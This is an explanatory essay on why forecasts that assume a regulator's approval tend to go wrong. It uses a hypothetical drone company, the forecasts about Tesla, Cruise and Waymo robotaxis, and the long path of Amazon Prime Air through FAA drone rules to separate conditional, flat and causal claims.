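# Why forecasts that assume regulatory hurdles will clear tend to fail

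## What the forecast says and how it can be wrong

Many forecasts about new technology depend on whether a regulator will let a company sell a product or run a service. Developers of self-driving cars, delivery drones, gene therapies and nuclear reactors all need such permission, and forecasters often treat it as the main obstacle, expecting wide use to follow once it is granted. This makes their prediction a *conditional forecast*, a forecast that one event will happen if another does. A well-known example comes from the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, which projects global temperatures under several scenarios of air pollution. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) formally defines a conditional forecast as a set of forecasts, one for each value the condition could take, and cites the IPCC's projections as an example.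 Companies usually publish only the forecast in which the regulator agrees.

Finding out whether such forecasts fail unusually often takes evidence and some agreement about what they claim. For example, a hypothetical drone company might announce in late 2026, "Once the aviation regulator approves our drones, we will serve ten cities by 2030."

The *condition* here is the regulator's approval. The *outcome* is a delivery service running in ten cities, and the *deadline* is 2030, which can generously be read as the end of that year. The *lag* is the time between the approval and the opening of the tenth city. The company gives no figure for the lag, but approval at the start of 2028 would leave at most three years before the deadline. A *hidden condition* is anything else the outcome needs that the company doesn't mention, such as landlords willing to lease launch sites or enough customers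 willing to pay to have parcels flown to them.

The forecast's outcome is ambiguous because "cities" can be counted in different ways. According to *Amazon Plans Major Expansion of Prime Air Drone Delivery in 2026* (Sleightholm, 2026), Amazon's drone service, Prime Air, ran from 11 locations in 10 US metropolitan areas in September 2026, and the company planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. A metropolitan area contains many towns, so the invented company might reach its ten "cities" from a single launch site among the right suburbs, while a stricter reader would want ten separate metropolitan areas. The condition is just as ambiguous, because approval of the aircraft, permission to fly it out of the pilot's sight and permission to fly it over crowded streets may be separate decisions, and the invented company has not said which it means.

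People also confuse the lag, which is only the time after permission, with the whole wait. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, unveiled Prime Air in December 2013 and guessed that it was at least four or five years away (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*). The years since then include design, testing and the wait for permission.

### Three claims that sound alike

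A reader can take the company's statement to mean that it will serve ten cities by 2030 (a flat forecast), that it will do so if approval comes (a conditional forecast), or that approval would cause it to do so (a causal claim). The word "once" encourages the flat reading, because people tend to use "once" for things they expect, as in "once the rain stops", and "if" for things they are unsure about. "If the regulator approves our drones" would have drawn attention to the risk.

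The gap between the conditional forecast and the causal claim is harder to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* illustrates it with the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar." Lambert's remarks may make seminars good, in which case his presence helps explain why this one went well. Or he may say little but be good at choosing which seminars to attend, in which case his presence is only evidence that it went well. Approval, likewise, can help a company expand or merely be evidence that it will. Suppose the regulator approves only companies that already have a reliable aircraft, trained crews and money for several years. Approved companies will then expand more often than others, and an investor can rightly treat approval as good news. But the same certificate would not help a company with none of these things expand.

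*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on proposals to guide decisions by betting markets, illustrates this with vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin die less often, so a bet that someone will die should cost less if it applies only when that person's level is high. Even a bettor who thinks the vitamin does nothing should pay less, because people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. The price is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone should take the pills, even though it is a good guide to who will live.

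Forecasting an outcome both with and without a condition helps, but doesn't establish how much the condition would change the outcome. The forecasting site Metaculus pairs such questions. In the example in its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it did not. Some or all of that 12-point difference could come from another factor that drives both events, a possibility that Metaculus' own advice on choosing pairs allows for.

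An investor deciding whether to buy the drone company's shares needs the flat forecast, while a legislator deciding whether to speed up approvals needs the causal claim. The company's announcement offers no evidence for the causal claim.

### Necessary but not sufficient

A *necessary* condition is one without which the outcome cannot happen, and a *sufficient* condition is one that guarantees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a locked front door. Using the key is necessary to open it without force, but may not be sufficient, since someone may also have bolted the door from the inside. If the drone company cannot lawfully fly without approval, then approval is necessary for its service. It is easy, but invalid, to infer from this that approval guarantees service.

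The philosopher J. L. Mackie called causes of this sort INUS conditions, short for "Insufficient but Necessary parts of a condition which is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient" in the encyclopedia's wording. Approval, a working aircraft, launch sites, crews, money and paying customers might together be enough for a ten-city drone service. Approval alone is not enough, but this combination fails without it. The combination is itself unnecessary, because the company could instead buy a rival that already holds a permit.

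The US drone industry describes its position in similar terms. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, has been preparing a rule on flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. Aviation Week's *Waypoint* reports that industry officials regard the rule as only a starting point for operating at commercial scale. Their caution is more telling because they have good reason to want the rule.

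Some of the obstacles concern what the drone can do, and others concern everything around it. *Capability* is what a system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it. For example, the company's drone can carry a two-kilogram parcel across a test range and lower it into a marked square. *Deployment* is use in ordinary life or business, at a scale that the claim must specify. ABC News' *Amazon will expand drone delivery to 500 US cities and towns* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that its expansion would bring drone delivery to tens of millions of customers. That is the number of people who could order by drone, and the number who do so every week might be far smaller.

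A *binding constraint* is the one obstacle whose removal would, by itself, let the outcome happen sooner. Approval is the binding constraint if getting it tomorrow would make the service reach its tenth city sooner. That would happen if the aircraft is finished, the sites are ready and customers are waiting. But if the drone still cannot fly in rain and no city will pay for a fair-weather service, approval is necessary but would not change the date. There may also be no binding constraint. If two obstacles will each take until 2032 to clear, removing only one does not make the outcome happen sooner. So a person who claims that approval would bring the service about is in effect claiming that approval is the binding constraint.

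### The chance of both events

The probability that approval comes and the ten cities follow is a product of two factors:

P(condition and outcome) = P(condition) × P(outcome given condition)

Suppose that approval by the end of 2030 has a probability of 0.6, and that the ten-city service, given approval, has a probability of 0.5. The *joint probability*, the chance that both happen, is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If approval is strictly necessary, 0.3 is also the probability of the flat forecast. If the company has some other route, such as buying the rival, that route adds a little. With a 0.1 chance of reaching ten cities without approval, the total is 0.3 + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.34. (A longer chain of conditions adds more factors, and difficulties of its own.)

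A reader of the announcement may nonetheless come away with 0.5, by taking the approval for granted, or with something higher, by also taking the company at its word about what follows. Even a careful company that published a number could cause confusion, because people do not agree on what a probability attached to an "if" sentence refers to. Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, told participants how often each combination of two events occurred and asked how probable a statement of the form "if p then q" was. They compared three ways of answering. For the drone company these would give:

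- 0.7, the probability that the company does not get approval and then miss its target;
- 0.5, the probability of the outcome given the condition;
- 0.3, the joint probability.

The experiments ruled out the reasoning behind 0.7. Half of the participants used the conditional probability, and most of the rest used the joint probability. So about half of the people who read "there is a 50% chance that we will serve ten cities if we get approval" will take 50% as the chance of serving ten cities once approval is granted, and many of the others will take it as the chance of both getting approval and serving ten cities. Readers of a company announcement also lack the frequencies that the participants were shown.

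The figure of 0.5 also depends on when approval comes. The deadline is fixed, so each month the regulator takes leaves one month less for opening cities. The invented numbers below break the same forecast down by approval date.

| Approval comes at the start of | Chance of this | Years left | Chance of ten cities in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 2028 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
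| 2029 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 2030 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.6 | | | 0.30 |

If the regulator runs one year late in every row, the chance of approval before the deadline drops from 0.6 to 0.5, because the last row falls outside the period. The chance of reaching ten cities if approval comes in time also drops, from 0.5 to 0.34, because later approvals leave less time to expand. The joint probability falls from 0.30 to 0.17, although the drones, sites and customers are unchanged. A company that promised ten cities "within three years of approval" would avoid this problem, because the three years would start only when the regulator approved.

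### Four possible results

At the end of 2030 approval has come or it has not, and the ten cities have their service or they do not.

| Approval came | Ten cities served | Flat forecast ("we will") | Conditional forecast ("we will if approval comes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True |
| Yes | No | False | False |
| No | Yes | True | Untested |
| No | No | False | Untested |

The conditional forecast is wrong only if the company gets approval and still doesn't operate in the ten cities. If approval never comes, the forecast is untested, and neither the company nor its critics can claim that events proved them right. This holds even if the company operates in ten cities without approval, though that would show that approval wasn't necessary.

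The label "untested" matches a long-standing treatment of conditionals by Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of modern probability theory. He compared a conditional statement to a bet that is called off if the condition fails. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) sets out the payments. In the drone company's case, a bettor stakes 50 cents, receives a dollar if approval comes and the cities follow, loses the stake if approval comes and they do not, and gets the 50 cents back if there is no approval. A bet that pays a dollar only if both events happen, with no refund, is worth 30 cents.

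Not everyone reads "if" this way. Baratgin, Politzer and colleagues (2018), in *The Psychology of Uncertainty and Three-Valued Truth Tables*, showed 58 Japanese undergraduates pictures of colored chips and asked whether sentences such as "If the chip is round, then it is red" were certainly true, certainly false or neither. When the students could see both shape and color, 37.9% followed de Finetti's pattern and answered "neither" whenever the chip was not round. Another 22.4% read "if" as "and", so they called the sentence false for every chip that was not round. Only 3.4% called it true in those cases. The study tested sentences about chips, not forecasts about drones, but if the pattern carries over, a fair number of people will judge the company's forecast false when the approval never came, and hardly anyone will judge it true.

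Metaculus follows de Finetti's rule and scores only the question whose condition came true. The other is never resolved, because nobody can observe what the company would have done with an approval it never received. For the same reason, no row of the table settles the causal claim. Even when approval comes and the cities follow, something else may have been the binding constraint. The announcement may also affect which row comes true by attracting investors or putting pressure on the regulator. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* covers forecasts that influence outcomes this way, and its definitions distinguish accuracy about conditions that can still occur from accuracy about those that cannot.

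From here on, a conditional forecast *fails* if its condition was met but the outcome had not happened by the deadline. If the service reaches its tenth city in 2032, two years late, the forecast has failed, but the lag is worth recording because a forecaster who is two years out has made a different mistake from one whose service never starts. If approval arrives only a month before the deadline and the outcome doesn't follow in time, the forecast fails by this definition, but we learn very little from it. A forecast without a deadline cannot fail in this sense, though it looks worse each year that the outcome doesn't happen. One miss does not refute a forecaster who gave the ten cities a probability of 0.5, so probability forecasts need scoring rules.

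These points are best settled before the result is known. Tetlock (2002), in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, followed experts as events seemed to confirm or contradict their conditional forecasts, and examined how far those who were wrong defended their existing beliefs. A vague condition makes such a defense easy, because the drone company can always say that the approval it received was not the one it meant.

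The claim that these forecasts tend to fail is about a *base rate*, the share of comparable past cases in which approval was followed by wide use. A list of famous disappointments can't establish that rate, because the count must also include the approvals that were followed by wide use, which are easier to forget.

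## Check whether approval is separate from readiness: self-driving cars

People have been predicting self-driving cars since at least 1940, and critics have already graded many of the predictions. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay mainly about AI, lists 31 of them to show how often early demonstrations persuaded forecasters that reliable self-driving was only a few years off. The oldest, from *Magic Motorways* (1940), predicted self-driving cars by 1960, and the newest came from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders graded 27 of the forecasts overoptimistic and the other four unknown.

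The list is a poor source for a base rate, even though its failure rate looks close to 100%. It leaves out people who expected a longer wait, including Allyn-Feuer, who says he wrote in 2016 that highly automated cars would not be on the market by 2021. Musk made eight of the 31 forecasts, including seven of the 27 graded as failures. The grades also depend on how strictly one reads the forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took some to mean cars in widespread use or on sale, and they note that test programs and pilot taxi services would make some true on a looser reading. The four forecasts graded as unknown had deadlines between 2023 and 2030. Musk's forecast for 2023 has since failed, as Tesla sold no robotaxi rides until 2025.

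The list also doesn't record which forecasters assumed that regulators would approve the cars. Several of Musk's entries match statements, described below, in which approval was either a later step or a condition. For most of the others, including Ford, BMW and Nissan, the list gives only a name and a pair of years. So the 27 failures are good evidence that people expected self-driving cars too early, but they don't show whether assuming approval contributed to the error.

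A closer test is to compare one person's forecasts with and without a condition about approval. The investment research company Hudson Labs (2026) scored 151 of Musk's public predictions about Tesla. Ten of them date from 2019 or 2020 and concern autonomy or robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves), and nine of those ten failed. The one that succeeded was a prediction, made eight days ahead, that Tesla would release a limited test version of its driving software. Only two of the nine failures include the condition "subject to regulatory approval" in Hudson Labs' wording, and several of the others hardly involved a regulator. In May 2019, for example, Musk predicted that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without human intervention by the end of the year, which the company could presumably have tried with an employee ready to take the wheel. Forecasts failed with or without the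 approval condition, and inadequate software would explain all nine failures.

### Musk's forecasts, scored

Musk set out the most detailed timetable in April 2019, at an investor event called Autonomy Day. He expected the technology between April and June 2020 and approval in a few states by the end of that year (The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year*). CleanTechnica (2019) also quotes him expecting approval "at least in some jurisdictions" towards the end of 2020. He was "very confident" that Tesla robotaxis would be running by then, though "not in all jurisdictions because we won't have regulatory approval everywhere", and he promised more than a million of them (The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019)). Many would be customers' own cars, turned into taxis by a software update. Because the cars and their owners already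 existed, only the software and the permit seemed to be missing, which helps to explain why approval could look like the last obstacle.

A year later, on 12 April 2020, he wrote that the robotaxi function would still be ready that year, subject to approval. On an earnings call on 29 April, he moved the service itself to 2021 and said only that Tesla "could" have robotaxis operating, "Not in all markets, but in some", as Teslarati reported.

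Musk later forecast approval itself, saying of California in October 2024, "I'd be shocked if we don't get approved next year" (Reuters, *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits*, 2026). In April 2025 he forecast paid rides in 10 to 20 fully autonomous cars in Austin, Texas, that June (Fortune).

| Forecast made | Outcome forecast | Role of approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
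| April 2019 | Driving without human intervention by mid-2020 | None | False |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Expected in some places by the end of 2020 | False: Tesla had none |
| 12 April 2020 | Robotaxi function ready in 2020 | Stated condition | False: the software still needed a supervising driver |
| 29 April 2020 | Robotaxis in some markets in 2021 | Stated condition | No service until June 2025 |
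| October 2024 | California approval in 2025 | The outcome itself | False: Tesla did not seek it |
| April 2025 | 10 to 20 fully autonomous cars in Austin in June 2025 | None mentioned | Partly true: about ten cars, each with a safety monitor |

The two forecasts from April 2020 should be scored differently, although both mention approval. A working robotaxi function is a capability that Tesla could have shown on a closed track without anyone's permission, so the forecast of one was false. The forecast of a service in some markets is harder to score because, under the previous section's definitions, it is untested wherever Tesla needed a permit and had none. Hudson Labs scored it as a failure because Tesla ran no driverless commercial service anywhere in 2021.

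Hudson Labs' verdict is more useful. A company decides when to apply for approval, so the forecast "we will launch once regulators approve" is never tested if the company never applies. Anyone scoring such a forecast should record whether the company applied, and count a failure to apply against the forecast.

### What the regulators were waiting for

In 2015, Musk explained why approval would not be separate from readiness. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reported that he expected complete autonomy in about two years and thought regulators would take another year to satisfy themselves that it was safe, or five years and more in some places. He also agreed with a draft California rule that would keep fully autonomous cars off public roads for the time being, because "The data is not yet there". He thought regulators would be comfortable once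 it became "statistically clear" that an autonomous car was safer. On this account, although the timelines differ, regulators and the company are both waiting for evidence that the car crashes less often than a person does.

Tesla's estimate of when regulators would approve self-driving cars was in effect an estimate of when it would have enough evidence. In a plan published in July 2016, the company expected worldwide approval to require something like 6 billion miles of driving, at a time when its cars were gathering just over 3 million a day (Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*). At that rate, collecting the data would have taken about five and a half years, until early 2022, though a growing fleet would have gathered it faster.

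California's rules also make approval depend on readiness. To carry paying passengers in driverless cars, a company needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates commercial ride-hailing. The DMV announced its current rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must first test with a safety driver in the car, then test without one, and only then apply to operate commercially. For ordinary cars, each testing phase requires 50,000 miles. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Automotive Fleet reported that earlier rules already required companies to certify that a car could operate without a driver before testing it that way. According to SFMTA,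 San Francisco's transport agency, a company must have a DMV permit to get one from the CPUC, and a driverless permit covers only a particular area and set of conditions.

Under rules like these, a year's delay in the software delays the safety evidence, and therefore the permit, by a year. So a company that says "we are awaiting approval" may have finished its car and be waiting for an official to read the file, or it may have a car that cannot yet pass and may not have sent a file at all. A forecaster who takes the phrase to mean that the technology is almost certainly ready has probably overestimated the chance that the car will be both ready and approved.

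Lifting a blanket ban is much closer to an event separate from readiness than granting one company a permit based on evidence about its cars. Until April 2026, California barred autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, so a heavy truck could not get a permit whatever its safety record. The state had meanwhile lost considerable ground in autonomous trucking to Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for testing and deployment, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Even now, the trucks must complete 500,000 test miles in each phase, so lifting the ban only allowed them to start the process.

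### Where Tesla needed less permission

If the need for approval had been holding Tesla back, the company should have started early and grown quickly wherever it needed little permission. Texas is the best test because it has far fewer regulatory barriers than California, according to Reuters. Tesla began selling rides in Austin on 22 June 2025, four and a half years after the end of 2020. It started with about ten cars, each with an employee in the front seat as a safety monitor. When analysts asked about new markets that October, Musk presented the slow start as Tesla's own caution about safety, saying "We probably could just let it loose in these cities" but that the company did not want to take a chance.

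In California, the second test case, Musk spent more than a year saying that a driverless service was months away, pending regulators' approval. State records show that Tesla did nothing in 2025 to obtain that approval. It logged no autonomous test miles on California roads that year, the sixth year in a row, and only 562 since 2016. By February 2026 it held only the entry-level permit, which requires a person in the driver's seat, and had not applied for any other. The "robotaxi" service it opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025 used human drivers assisted by Tesla's software. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the state's DMV, told Reuters that Tesla was implying it was ready and waiting on regulators, when in fact "regulators are ready, and they are not."

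A slow approval process is a reason for a company with a safe car to apply early, though Tesla might reply that such a company could still avoid California because of the delay. It had complained to the DMV about minimum mileages, having to test on the state's own roads and "overly burdensome reporting requirements". These burdens are real, but the mileage is small for a company with a working fleet. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no monitor aboard in the week ending 18 October 2026. At that pace, both 50,000-mile phases would take less than two days of driving. Writing the safety case and waiting for the agency would take much longer.

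By June 2026 Tesla was running fully driverless robotaxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). In its best week by late October, its cars drove 558,000 driverless miles across all its markets. As its software has improved, permission has begun to matter more. In June 2026 the company asked Nevada to let it run up to 5,000 robotaxis around Las Vegas. Nevada's July order allowed ten, confined them to the area around the Strip, kept passenger trips off roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour and barred pickups at the main airport (Popa (2026), *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, already had about 50 cars in the city.

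Nevada's regulator is plainly an obstacle to an eleventh Tesla robotaxi in Las Vegas. But its order also requires "appropriate human supervision", which suggests that officials were not yet satisfied with the software, so approval and readiness may not be separate there. In Houston, the supply of cars, or Tesla's caution about adding them, may matter more than permits do. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla enlarged its Houston service area in October 2026 but had only 34 cars to cover it. A national forecast that begins "once regulators approve" would miss this difference between the two cities.

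### Cruise: a service that lost its permit

Tesla's forecasts failed before the permits came, while Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, got its permits and then lost them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes what happened in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Cruise was the first company to run a regular robotaxi service in the downtown of a major city, San Francisco, through an app anyone could download. It then opened in several other cities. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, investors had put about $15 billion into Cruise by 2023 and valued it at $21 billion.

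Then a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged the injured person for tens of feet. Brooks writes that the company was not entirely open about its operational and safety problems, including this one. The Drive reported that the DMV suspended Cruise's permits after a string of incidents, including the pedestrian crash. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Cruise's permit to carry passengers as suspended. GM halted the service in late 2023 and shut it down completely in December 2024.

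Suppose someone had predicted, "If California approves Cruise's service, Cruise will be running robotaxis across the country by the end of 2025." That forecast would have failed because it depended on at least two unstated conditions: that Cruise would keep its permit and that GM would keep funding it.

The case also shows that approval is limited evidence of readiness, because a regulator can judge a car only on the miles it has driven so far. A small fleet may drive for a long time without meeting a pedestrian whom another car has just thrown into its path, while a larger fleet will meet such cases sooner. In California, approval remained conditional on safety after it was granted, and the DMV's 2026 rules extend this by letting the agency limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather. It is hard to say how much Cruise's software and its conduct after the crash each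 contributed to its failure. A company that had handled the crash more openly might have recovered its permit.

### Waymo: approval followed by wide use

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the clearest success. It drove more than 13 million test miles in California and received seven regulatory approvals there between 2014 and 2023. The last let it charge passengers for driverless rides. By June 2026 it was selling more than 500,000 rides a week in 11 US cities with 3,500 vehicles, about 20 rides per vehicle per day. In the second quarter of 2026 its cars averaged 3.90 million miles a week without a human driver, about seven times as many as Tesla drove in its best week.

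Someone who predicted in 2023 that California's approval would lead to wide use in the Bay Area by the end of 2026 would have been right. Waymo's Bay Area cars alone now drive more miles each week than Tesla's whole driverless fleet. The lags were still long:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First California approval, 2014 | Permission to charge for driverless rides, 2023 | About nine years |
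| Permission to charge, 2023 | More weekly miles in the Bay Area than Tesla drives nationally, by the second quarter of 2026 | About three years |
| DMV approval of new areas, 2025 | CPUC approval of the same areas, August 2026 | Approved the following year |
| CPUC approval, August 2026 | Service throughout the new areas | No date announced |

Most of the wait came before the 2023 permission, while Waymo was gathering evidence and approvals. A forecaster who assumed a short wait after the first permit would have been far too optimistic, but the same assumption could have worked quite well after the last permit. We should expect this if approval depends on readiness, because much of the hard work is done by the time the final permit arrives.

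The same approval can determine when service starts in one city but not in another. On 14 August 2026, the CPUC cleared Waymo to operate in the rest of the Bay Area, in Sacramento and across Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Waymo said it would expand gradually. It was preparing to carry passengers without a driver in San Diego later that summer, so the approval may well have been the last thing it needed there. In Sacramento, Waymo was still validating its technology when the permit arrived, so an earlier decision might not have brought the service forward.

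Waymo has also held its cars back where it already had permission to run them. In 2026 it took them off freeways for six weeks after videos showed them driving erratically through construction zones. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and stationary Waymo cars blocked many intersections. The software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requested human confirmation, and more than 7,000 dark signals produced more requests than the staff could answer promptly. Waymo said it had introduced these checks during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. A company can be ready to run a hundred cars but not a thousand, so a regulator's decision about the smaller fleet doesn't settle whether the company is ready to run the larger one. Even so, Waymo estimates from more than 220 million miles of driving that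 its cars have 94% fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers.

Even Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, succeeded later than Google's founders first estimated. One of them predicted in 2012 that self-driving cars would arrive by 2017, a forecast that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders graded overoptimistic. In 2015, Google hoped to have its technology on the market by 2020. Waymo counts its miles without a human driver from 2020, so that forecast was roughly right if a small service qualifies, but several years too early for a service of the size Waymo has since reached. Of the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven without a human driver by the middle of 2026, nearly a fifth came in the previous three months.

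### Two forecasters who expected a long wait

Some people expected the delays. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, was asked at a London event in 2013 when robotaxis would arrive there. He answered, partly as a joke, 22 June 2026. In *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), he calls the date "impossibly spot on" and says he based it on his real expectations at the time.

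His guess was certainly better than most of the 31 in the list, but his evidence for its success is that three companies were waiting for regulators to let them start. They were not yet carrying passengers, so strictly speaking the robotaxis had not arrived as the date approached. He also doesn't say in his post whether the companies had cars ready for London's streets. As with Tesla in California, we need to check whether a company "waiting on regulators" is otherwise ready before counting it as nearly there. A single date, offered half in jest, is also weak evidence of skill, however close it came.

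Brooks has a longer record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight, many of them in the form "no earlier than" a given year, and he has reviewed them every January since. Readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic. After eight years, he judges that the predictions held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. He scores them himself, but the original text is still available for others to check.

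Brooks explains his caution by separating four speeds that he thinks people confuse: how fast new research ideas appear, how fast hype grows, how fast companies deploy a technology at scale, and how fast its effects spread through the economy. A good demonstration is evidence about the research, and people wrongly expect deployment to move at the same pace. Approval is not one of the four, and a forecaster who follows Brooks would attribute most of the delay to the slow growth of fleets.

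Brooks did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches increased by 38% a year for eight years. He calls this a very high sustained rate for any complex technology. At that rate, Waymo's 3,500 vehicles would take almost 18 years to become a million, the number of robotaxis that Musk promised for 2020. Waymo may well grow faster than that for a while, since small fleets can double quickly and cars are simpler to build than rockets. But regulatory approval could not have turned Tesla's fleet into a million working robotaxis within months in 2020, because the software still needed a driver.

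Brooks also treats regulation partly as a test that companies pass or fail. He writes that Tesla faces regulatory obstacles "that both Waymo and Zoox have long been able to satisfy". When competitors can get permits under the same rules, the rules alone poorly explain why another company cannot, though a rule may suit one company's technology better than another's. He expects success over the next decade to depend on how often humans have to intervene, because that determines whether a robotaxi service makes money.

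Brooks may have been too cautious in one case. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service and that only Waymo and Zoox mattered in the United States. By June, Tesla was running driverless cars in three Texas cities. In October its weekly mileage in Austin passed the 406,000 miles that Waymo had averaged there in the spring. That comparison sets Tesla's best week against a Waymo figure about four months older. Mileage also doesn't measure how often Tesla's staff have to help the cars, so by Brooks's standard it can't establish whether Tesla runs a real service. But anyone who took Tesla's missed forecasts from 2019 and 2020 as proof that the service would never come would already have had to change their mind.

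## Check what the approval permits: delivery drones

Waymo received seven California approvals over nine years, and each permitted something different. American delivery drones have come into use through a similar series of partial permissions. In 2012, Congress first told the FAA to bring drones into the national airspace, and the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* calls the agency's method since then a "phased, incremental approach". A forecast that begins "once drones are approved" could refer to any of these phases, most of which did not allow the service people had in mind.

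| Permission | What became legal | What stayed forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Small-drone rule (Part 107), August 2016 | Commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, in daylight and below 400 feet, by any pilot who passes a test | Flying out of the pilot's sight or over bystanders, unless the FAA grants a waiver |
| Air-carrier certificates, from 2019 | Carrying other people's goods for pay beyond the pilot's sight | Doing so without observers on the ground, unless the FAA agrees |
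| Waivers and exemptions for single companies, mainly from 2023 | Deliveries with no observers | The same flights by other companies, or outside the waiver's conditions |
| General rule for flights beyond sight (Part 108), proposed August 2025 | Nothing yet | Flights beyond sight without individual permission |

The 2016 rule allowed deliveries for pay, as long as the drone stayed within one state and within its pilot's view. A small drone is hard to see from more than about half a mile away, so a headline announcing that drones could now deliver parcels would have been accurate but misleading. The FAA could waive the line-of-sight requirement for a company inspecting a pipeline, but not for one carrying other people's goods for pay. The rule therefore gave surveyors most of what they needed but gave delivery companies very little.

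Delivery companies had to qualify as air carriers instead, as charter airlines do. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, became the first drone operator certified as an air carrier in April 2019, and Amazon was certified in August 2020. Amazon still had to post observers to watch the sky until May 2024, when the FAA accepted its onboard system for avoiding other aircraft. A company can legally operate with observers, but it will struggle to make money or grow if it has to pay people to watch each flight.

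The general rule would replace these case-by-case permissions with standard requirements. Congress required the FAA to propose the rule by September 2024 and finish it within 16 months of the proposal. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and sent the final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). It was still under review when the deadline for the final rule passed on 7 December 2026 (Ryan 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

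Even this rule would apply differently in different places. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones, but not when using an airport or heliport, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas. A company that wants to serve a dense city center may therefore gain less from the rule than one that serves suburbs. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026, and Congress's auditors later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the agency is also starting a separate program to study drone flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

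### Bezos's four or five years

Jeff Bezos hedged his forecast when he made it on television on 1 December 2013. In the transcript, 60 Minutes' *Amazon's Jeff Bezos looks to the future* (2013), he described autonomous drones that could carry five pounds up to ten miles from a warehouse and deliver in half an hour. He said the service could not start before 2015, the earliest the FAA could have rules ready, and added, "could it be, you know, four, five years? I think so." He called himself an optimist and said the hard part was making the drone reliable enough that it would never land on someone's head.

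The Washington Times (2013) reported that drones would handle much of Amazon's delivery within five years, and that the company already had the technology and was waiting for FAA approval. Amazon had encouraged this reading with a statement in which, according to the newspaper, it called the FAA the big holdup. Anyone scoring the forecast should use the transcript, in which Bezos gave no share of deliveries and expected years of further engineering.

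| What Bezos forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Not before 2015 | True |
| Delivery service within four or five years, so by December 2018 | False: a private trial in England began in 2016 with two customers, and American service began in December 2022 |
| Up to five pounds | True of the 2026 service |
| Ten-mile radius | Not reached: about 7.5 miles in 2026 |
| Delivery in half an hour | True of the fastest orders: most take around an hour |

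The 2026 figures come from Amazon's own account, *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026). Each American site covers about 175 square miles, a circle with a radius of roughly 7.5 miles. A ten-mile radius would cover 314 square miles. Bezos described the eventual product quite well but was off by about four years on when Americans could order from it.

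It is harder to say how much of the delay the FAA caused. If "the rules from the FAA" meant the 2016 rule, the condition was met with more than two years to spare and the forecast failed. If it meant permission for the service he described, the forecast was still untested in December 2018, because Amazon did not get its air-carrier certificate until 20 months later. But Amazon took another 28 months after that to deliver to its first American customers, so the certificate was probably not the only thing missing. As with Tesla, getting the certificate earlier might also have required having an aircraft ready earlier.

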